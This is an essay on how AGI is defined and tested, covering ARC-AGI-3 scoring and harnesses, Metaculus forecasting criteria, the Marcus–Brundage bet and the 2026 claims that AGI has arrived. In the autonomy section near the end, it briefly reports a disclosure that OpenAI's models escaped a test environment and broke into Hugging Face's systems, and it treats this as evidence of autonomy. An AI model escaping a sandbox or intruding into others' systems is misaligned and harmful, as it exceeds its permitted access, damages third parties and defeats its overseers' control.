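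The cap of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (*ARC-AGI-3* gives the highest possible level score as 115%, although its printed formula allows 132%.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

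Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.59 and the weights to 15, so the system gets 37% for the game, even though it completed four of the five levels. A fairly capable system can therefore get a low score. If the system had also completed level 5 in 100 actions, its score would have risen only to 46%.

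The score covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it counts the experience a system gains during the game but not the knowledge and practice it had beforehand. New, private games are meant to keep differences in prior knowledge and practice small, but they can't rule out practice on similar games.

### The rise from 0.50%

At the benchmark's release, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. The scores below are from the private games and use ARC Prize's minimal set-up, which it now calls the Standard harness.

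| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By early July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

It is unclear how much of Opus 5's jump came from general ability. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning, and the model solved five games that no system had solved before. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller, and it only tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games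 of this kind, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

GPT-6 Astra doubled Opus 5's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote itself compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed sequences of moves, such as which parts of a mechanism to extend or shorten.

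Later scores are close to the maximum. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the series above, because ARC Prize's list doesn't identify the harness used, and its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches a result obtained with a different harness from the one used in that series.

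Some recent models still do badly at the games in ARC-AGI-3, and being good at the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 evidently doesn't guarantee a high score. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published the score of 62.7% and a score of 99.9% on the same day, for the same model on the same private games. The scores differed because of what the model could remember between moves.

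The Standard harness treats each move as a new request. The model receives the game and its own earlier replies, including any notes it wrote, but not the private reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history can hold at most 42 grids. The median human player needed about 50 actions for one level of a public game, so the harness could delete the start of that level before a model finishes it.

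The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. When the history gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
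|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

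OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness in July. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its models learn and work with these settings in its own products, so deleting their reasoning forces them to figure out the game again on every move. Opus 5's 30.16% came from the harder private games, so Sol's 38.3% doesn't show that Sol was better.

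There is a good case for the Standard harness as well. It tests every company's models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing more. Deciding what to write down is also part of intelligence, because a player who understands a game knows which facts will matter later. If the developer's software handles memory, the score partly reflects its engineers' work.

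The benchmark's designers had reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University developed one on a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Self-reported scores on the public games are even weaker evidence, because anyone designing a harness has access to those games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness called Tycho at 100% in July.

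The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategy for the games and works across nearly the entire private set. Chollet accepted this distinction in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

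OpenAI has the stronger argument about the comparison with people. ARC Prize's testers had no notepad, but they could remember why they had pressed a key a minute earlier. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on brief notes would play much worse too. Astra's results at low effort also support OpenAI's argument. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without it Astra did more of its thinking in the visible replies, which the harness keeps. Judging the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, would also favour the adapter.

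The Standard score is still useful for comparing how well models manage with notes alone. The adapter's memory lasts only as long as the game, so the 99.9% score doesn't show that Astra would still know the rules a week later, or that it has overcome the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

People and models may also see the games differently, because people look at a picture while the models in OpenAI's tests received a grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the same format with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model use Python code to process its past observations, which may have helped it perceive the grid as well as plan.

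### Human parity at a higher price

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described this on OpenAI's launch page as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. Instead, frontier models tend either to fail to understand how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

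People are still much cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Chollet's definition doesn't count this difference against Astra because his formula doesn't include money, but it would matter to an employer.

### Whether ARC Prize has moved the threshold

ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra to be AGI. It said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and its reasons are sound. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires the ability to learn any human skill, and success at 55 small games is evidence of that ability for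 only a few skills.

ARC Prize has been open about its plan to announce a harder test whenever a system passes the current one. When OpenAI's o3 achieved its breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) already announced a successor. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target", although the definition of AGI on the same page is fixed and only the test changes. ARC Prize also made its latest test easier to pass when it began to report Provider Adapter scores, since its original policy excluded harnesses from the official results.

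The more serious problem is that ARC Prize has no list of skills that would satisfy its definition. Failing a test can show that a system is not AGI, but no test so far could show that a system is AGI. The slogan of the series, "easy for humans, hard for AI", suggests that the natural end point is when designers can no longer find such tasks.

The foundation's next subjects don't fit that slogan. In September 2026 it was exploring how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, but hardly anyone can design a better AI system or start a new field of science. If ARC Prize made those abilities a condition of AGI, it would move the threshold from what ordinary people can do to what exceptional people can do. A test in which people and AI systems learn a new job over several days, retaining what they learned from one day to the next, would be closer to Chollet's definition and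 still easy for people.

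## Criteria written for forecasting questions, surveys and bets

People who write forecasting questions and bets have to decide in advance what would count as AGI, in enough detail for somebody else to answer yes or no years later. They are less free to change the criteria later than ARC Prize is, because others have already made predictions under the original wording. ARC Prize can announce a harder test whenever a system passes the current one.

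The best-known criteria of this kind come from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts. Its users predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and, in a separate question, when the first "general" one will. Both questions were still open in late October 2026, with median forecasts of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one.

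### Four tests for weakly general AI

The weak question dates from January 2020 and is now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the term AGI without "weakly". It requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

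- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

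The Winograd questions are the easiest for current systems. Each contains a pronoun, and the solver needs common sense to work out what it refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" means the trophy. The systems of 2026 almost certainly pass this item.

The AI systems of 2026 are also good enough at mathematics for the SAT item, which required only about 600 points out of 800 in 2016. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks on the mathematics in South Korea's entrance exam after converting the pages into images. But the item also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. A company that trains its models on much of the internet would find it hard to prove that it met this limit, so a model could far exceed the required score and still not clearly meet the criterion.

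The conversation test depends on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has ended. Its silver medal was for a program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in a text conversation, and no program ever won it. A separate question on the medal, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed as "Ambiguous" a month after it opened. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes the conversation test as the hardest of the four items because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike the SAT, a judge can keep asking about whatever seems to trouble the system.

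Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a controlled Turing test in 2025, which they describe in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges who guessed at random would pick the AI half of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a human persona, but only 36% of the time without the persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

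GPT-4.5 did pass under those conditions, since judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual people. The result is weaker evidence for the Metaculus item, because ELIZA's score suggests that many judges were easy to fool. The persona's effect also shows that the test partly measures whether a model will pretend to be human. Training a model to admit it is an AI will lower its score without making it less capable.

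That leaves Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to find keys and avoid traps, often going a long time without a reward. According to Blockchain News, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that this was the only item left. Specialised programs have got through the game, but with far more than 100 hours of practice. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter suggests that a frontier system might now learn it within 100 hours, although ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, requires good timing. In November 2025, forecasters on a related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), were still waiting for an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes.

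### Why the weak question is still open

One system has to pass all four tests. Metaculus adds that the system must be "unified", able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem and report its progress in the Atari game. In 2020 this rule excluded a collection of specialised programs. In early 2025 a bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* still cited both the rule and the game as reasons to bet against. The rule is much less of an obstacle now, because a frontier model can read images, solve exam questions and talk about what it is doing.

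The rule still matters when evidence comes from several models. OpenAI reported a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of Astra's release, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society points out that this makes the result a poor demonstration of Astra's own abilities. Similarly, GPT-4.5's Turing-test result and Claude's exam result can't be combined to show that a single system is weakly general.

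The question can close if somebody demonstrates such a system or if its developers make a confident, credible statement that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. But no company has much commercial reason to test its systems on an old Atari game and in a Loebner-type contest, so the question could stay open for some time after a capable system exists.

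The middle half of the combined forecast, read in late October, ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Forecasters therefore saw about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public. They could include past dates because the question's answer is the date when a system's abilities became public, even if the ruling comes later. Some forecasters may also have left old predictions unchanged.

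### A longer conversation and a model Ferrari

The general question has the same one-system rule but different tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, gives these criteria:

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Robotics | Follow readable instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent |
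| Examinations | Average at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt |

Jones and Bergen's experiment was much less demanding than this conversation test. Their judges had five minutes and only text, whereas the Metaculus test calls for difficult questions designed to expose the machine. Length alone makes a test much harder to pass. If a judge had a 5% chance of catching the system in each five-minute stretch, the system would go undetected through a two-hour conversation only 29% of the time (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). In late 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when a system would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029.

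The examinations come from MMLU, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Leading models had averaged over 90% on it by early 2025, but the minimum of 75% in every field may be impossible to reach because of errors in the questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. If enough of the official answers are wrong, an excellent virologist could score below 75% on the virology section.

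OpenAI's perfect result at the 2025 university programming contest suggests that its models could solve most interview-level problems. But APPS is an older benchmark that companies rarely report now, and it gives credit for a problem only if the first attempt passes every check.

There is less evidence on the model car. In 2018 Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two robot arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, including planning (*Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?*). But the researchers had already coded the order of the steps, whereas the Metaculus item requires the system to follow human-readable instructions. A detailed model car also has much smaller parts than a chair. A frontier model could probably read the manual and plan the steps today, but it is unknown whether it could control robotic hands well enough. The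 AGI Society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on several abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

Forecasters seemed to expect a robotic task like this one to be the last requirement AI would meet. In October 2025 the median forecast for the general question was June 2033, four years after the median for the long Turing test. The comparison is rough, because about ten times as many people had answered the general question as the Turing test question.

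Over the next year, the median for the general question moved about two and a half years earlier, while the median for the weak one moved only six weeks earlier. A likely reason is that better models don't bring the forecast date forward much when the main uncertainty is whether anybody will run the tests.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with a broader test in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage) sets out the bet, which is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't.

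At these odds, Brundage would normally have to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense. But both men promised to donate their stake whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity. Other forecasters were much less confident than he was, giving him a 17% chance in January 2025 on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

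The bet covers four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four at the limits of human ability. The judges haven't yet ruled on any of them, so the last column gives only rough estimates.

| Task | Level | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Uncertain |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably possible |
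| Write short biographies and obituaries to *New York Times* standard, without hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Possible, but reliability is unproven |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Done for small puzzle games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Plausible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Probably not yet |
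| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | Best humans | No convincing example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | No convincing example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best humans | Arguable in mathematics |
| Convert proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Best humans | Close |

A system that can do all six easier tasks still needs to do two of the four hardest ones. Brundage could therefore win without a prize-worthy book or screenplay if the judges accepted both the discoveries and the mathematical proofs.

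The novel is probably the safest of the ten, because a whole book fits easily into a long context window. A film also requires good vision, and poor vision caused most of the models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam. For legal briefs, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a manager at Harvey, a legal AI company, who praised GPT-6 Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions. But the quotation comes from OpenAI's own launch announcement and doesn't include how often the model invents a case.

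"Reliably" makes the programming task very hard. If it means that nine out of ten 10,000-line programs have no bugs, and bugs occur at random, the system can make only about one bug per 95,000 lines. Few professional teams could show that their code is that good, and testing can't prove that a program has no bugs.

Marcus and Brundage later relaxed the rules for the proofs. The AI has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all of them right. Each paper may rely only on results that are already in a formal library or a few pages of further reading away. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, the computer had confirmed a correct proof, but of a different statement from the theorem in the accompanying paper.

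At that error rate, a system would convert 20 papers without such a mistake about 6% of the time. To have a 50% chance of success, it would need to get about 97% of papers right. OpenAI's papers contained new research, so the papers in the bet might be easier. The bet also allows about ten weeks of human work per task, which people could use to check that each file states the right theorem. Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose objections led to the new rules, has since conceded a different bet, on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal (Be Giant, *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*).

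The strongest candidates for a Nobel-calibre discovery are also in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be important enough, but Levent Alpoge contributed to it, and the bet allows little or no human involvement. Novaknown adds that nobody could explain why the original version worked, and a proof that people don't understand can hardly change how they think about a subject. OpenAI also has a proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics of particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but that OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof. A cautious judge would therefore wait for independent mathematicians to check it.

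Marcus thinks AI is far from being able to do eight of the tasks. He predicted that no single system would do more than four by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In August 2026 he wrote that he would be surprised if Astra managed even five (Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*). A forum user in *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a post in which he said he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten. That may be true of formal attempts, but the bet's judges can also give credit for a task nobody has tried, as long as a system could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of work. By that rule, the count for late 2026 looks to be above zero but below eight.

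### How hard an AGI test should be

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They didn't claim that a system with fewer successes can't be AGI, but other people have since used the list as if eight were required. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes the list as a way to make the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues concrete. But the bet is older than that definition, and its tasks are harder than the definition requires. The definition uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and hardly any well-educated adults can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which is one of the tasks.

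The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He is right about the ten tasks. His example, however, involved an older model, GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. That isn't one of the ten tasks, but most people would expect an AGI to do it alone.

The consultancy Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence (*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the list as a minimum for AGI. Marcus (2022) set a lower pass mark in an earlier list, written for a $100,000 bet that he offered Elon Musk. AI had to meet only three of the five benchmarks in that list to count as AGI.

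### What experts predict under stricter definitions

Surveys of experts use definitions that cover far more work than the Metaculus tests do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median date is 2050.

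That date assumes that such a system arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. Giving the 2050 date without the condition would make the experts sound more confident than they were.

The word "every" makes this definition very strict, because an AI could fail it on a single occupation, such as family therapy, where many clients want to talk to a person. The Metaculus general question requires a robot but doesn't include occupations. Its forecasters could therefore expect a system in 2030 that the institute's experts would not count as AGI.

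AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which it defines as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its latest median forecast is 2042. That is eight years earlier than the date for the institute's definition, even though AI Impacts also includes physical tasks and cost, which should make the date later. The wording may not explain the gap, because the two groups of respondents also differ.

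AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides a cleaner test, because its respondents all came from the same pool of researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that people answer very differently when they imagine an entire job instead of its parts.

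| Question | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Public forecasters, 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Public forecasters, 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | AI researchers, latest survey | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

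Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* used an even looser definition. It listed some personal tasks and required one AI to do more than five of them with little effort from the user. Its creator decided that this had happened before 2026. Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is close to the weak Metaculus date, even though his test is much broader.

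Forecasters don't always respond to the details of a definition. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* noticed that the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts were both 2030, even though their criteria differed. Forecasters may see "AGI" in the title and predict whatever they mean by it, in which case the median isn't really an answer to the question as written.

### When the criteria age

Fixed criteria prevent people from moving the threshold after a system reaches it, but they also preserve the original guesses about what would be difficult. In 2020 it seemed reasonable that a machine able to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do school mathematics and learn an Atari game would be fairly general. Language models then learned to do the first two without acquiring long-term memory or the ability to recognise their own failures, neither of which the criteria test.

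The weak question might therefore resolve without any new general ability, if a developer trained an ordinary frontier model to pass as human in a chat and gave it a harness for Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger question is vulnerable too. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves it would not feel like AGI to the market's creator, although only a handful of people had traded.

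Metaculus could update its tests, but forecasts made before and after the change would then be about different questions. Marcus and Brundage gave their judges wide discretion and, if necessary, months to decide. This makes it harder to win on a technicality, but anyone forecasting the bet has to predict the judges' standards as well as the progress of AI.

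## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

While forecasters were still betting on when AGI would arrive, others declared that it already had. The most careful argument for this view is a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. *Nature* published it at the start of February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its full title, according to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), is "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear".

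### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that Chen's group looks for both breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. A system also doesn't have to think as people do or surpass them.

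They set no exact threshold. The philosophy blog post Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that any such line is "inevitably arbitrary". People clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, so a system can belong with people even if nobody knows where the boundary lies. Instead of a single test, they use three levels of evidence:

| Level | Evidence | Do current models meet it? |
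|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not necessary, since few people meet it |

The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

- People have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or can do everything.
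- People recognise it in each other from behaviour, and it is fair to judge machines in the same way.
- Current language models show at least as much breadth and depth as anyone asks of a person.
- Nothing that the models lack, such as a body, is necessary for general intelligence.
- Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

The premise that people have general intelligence is the safest. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Daily Nous post, points out that Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it. But that view would hardly change the result. If human intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities, an AI system with a similar collection still matches a human, which is all most definitions of AGI require.

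### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the premise about behaviour, arguing that good answers alone can't prove intelligence. If a computer looked up its replies in a huge table that listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation, it would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Such a table could never exist, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant. Once it is clear that an unintelligent system could in principle give the right answers, the only remaining question is how big it must be, and he thinks language models have shown that it can be fairly small.

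He also argues that holding a machine to a different standard isn't biased. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if they know the shelves are full of convincing imitations. Engineers have spent years training language models to produce text like a person's, so such text is weaker evidence of a human-like mind when it comes from a model.

How much Maudlin's objection matters depends on what AGI means. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so Maudlin's table would qualify if anyone could build it. His objection has more force against the *Nature* comment, which is about intelligence itself.

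There is also a more practical reason to judge people and models by different standards. Chen and colleagues correctly observe that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models provide. But weak evidence is enough for a person because human abilities tend to go together, whereas a language model may win a medal at a mathematics olympiad and still forget last week's conversation.

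### Breadth, depth and a shifting definition

The evidence was already good in February for the areas that Chen and colleagues name. Models had outperformed nearly all the students at the 2025 university programming contest, and judges in a Turing test had picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual people.

"Almost all cognitive tasks" is a harder standard. Two months after the comment appeared, the best model on AutomationBench completed only a tenth of its office tasks. GPT-5, one of the leading models of the previous autumn, had scored zero for long-term memory storage. It is hard to claim that a system can do almost all cognitive tasks if it can't retain what it learns from one day to the next, although neither result shows that the models were bad at most such tasks.

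Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues change their definition partway through their argument. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call the comparison biased towards humans when critics point to human abilities that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

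General intelligence is not enough to meet some definitions of AGI. A person with severe amnesia has general intelligence, but would struggle to hold most jobs and would lose many points on the psychometric test of AGI. In the same discussion, David Duffy compares language models to people with neurological deficits, such as memory loss, who he thinks still have general intelligence. If he is right, the *Nature* argument can be correct about general intelligence even if the models are not AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it.

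### A body, autonomy and learning

Chen and colleagues reply to many objections, including that language models merely recombine their training data, lack a sense of self and have no model of the world. They argue that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Their replies to objections about bodies, autonomy, learning and errors matter most for definitions of AGI.

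Some critics object that AI systems lack a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent because he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, who stresses that he isn't an expert, finds this unfair to the critics. They think general intelligence develops through feedback from the environment, which Hawking got through his body all his life. Still, an AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again also gets feedback from an environment, though a much narrower one. Most definitions of AGI exclude physical work, so the reply from Chen and colleagues is good enough for those definitions.

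**Autonomy.** Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to reach them, neither of which an oracle does.

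The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous systems" also excludes oracles. But the systems have changed since February. Axios mentions a July disclosure that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This partly answers Conner's objection, because agents that do this choose steps that nobody assigned to them, even if a person set the original task.

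One objection is that language models need enormous amounts of text to learn words, whereas children need only a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equal at chess, but if both took up a new game, the slower learner would be a beginner for much longer, and a general system has to handle new games. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher, adds that the difference in data is so large that the models must learn in an entirely different way.

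GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened this objection, because the model learned most levels in fewer moves than the median player who completed them. But it probably needed far more training than a person does to learn this quickly, and it doesn't automatically keep what it learns.

**Errors.** Models state falsehoods with confidence, but Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and biases. Freschi answers that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter notes that a philosophy professor can usually state the limits of her knowledge, so listeners know when to be careful. This objection seems stronger than Freschi's, because an employer can work around an assistant who is wrong 5% of the time and knows when, but has to have everything checked if the assistant is wrong just as often and always sounds certain.

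The argument in *Nature* therefore works best against people who demand perfection and so confuse AGI with superintelligence. It doesn't show that the models available in February could learn a job, remember it and notice most of their own mistakes, as an ordinary employee does.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a much vaguer claim when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and closed the briefing by welcoming them to it. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes these remarks from The New Stack and concludes that Brockman was treating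 AGI as a marketing term.

OpenAI was more cautious in writing. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials do not formally claim AGI. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

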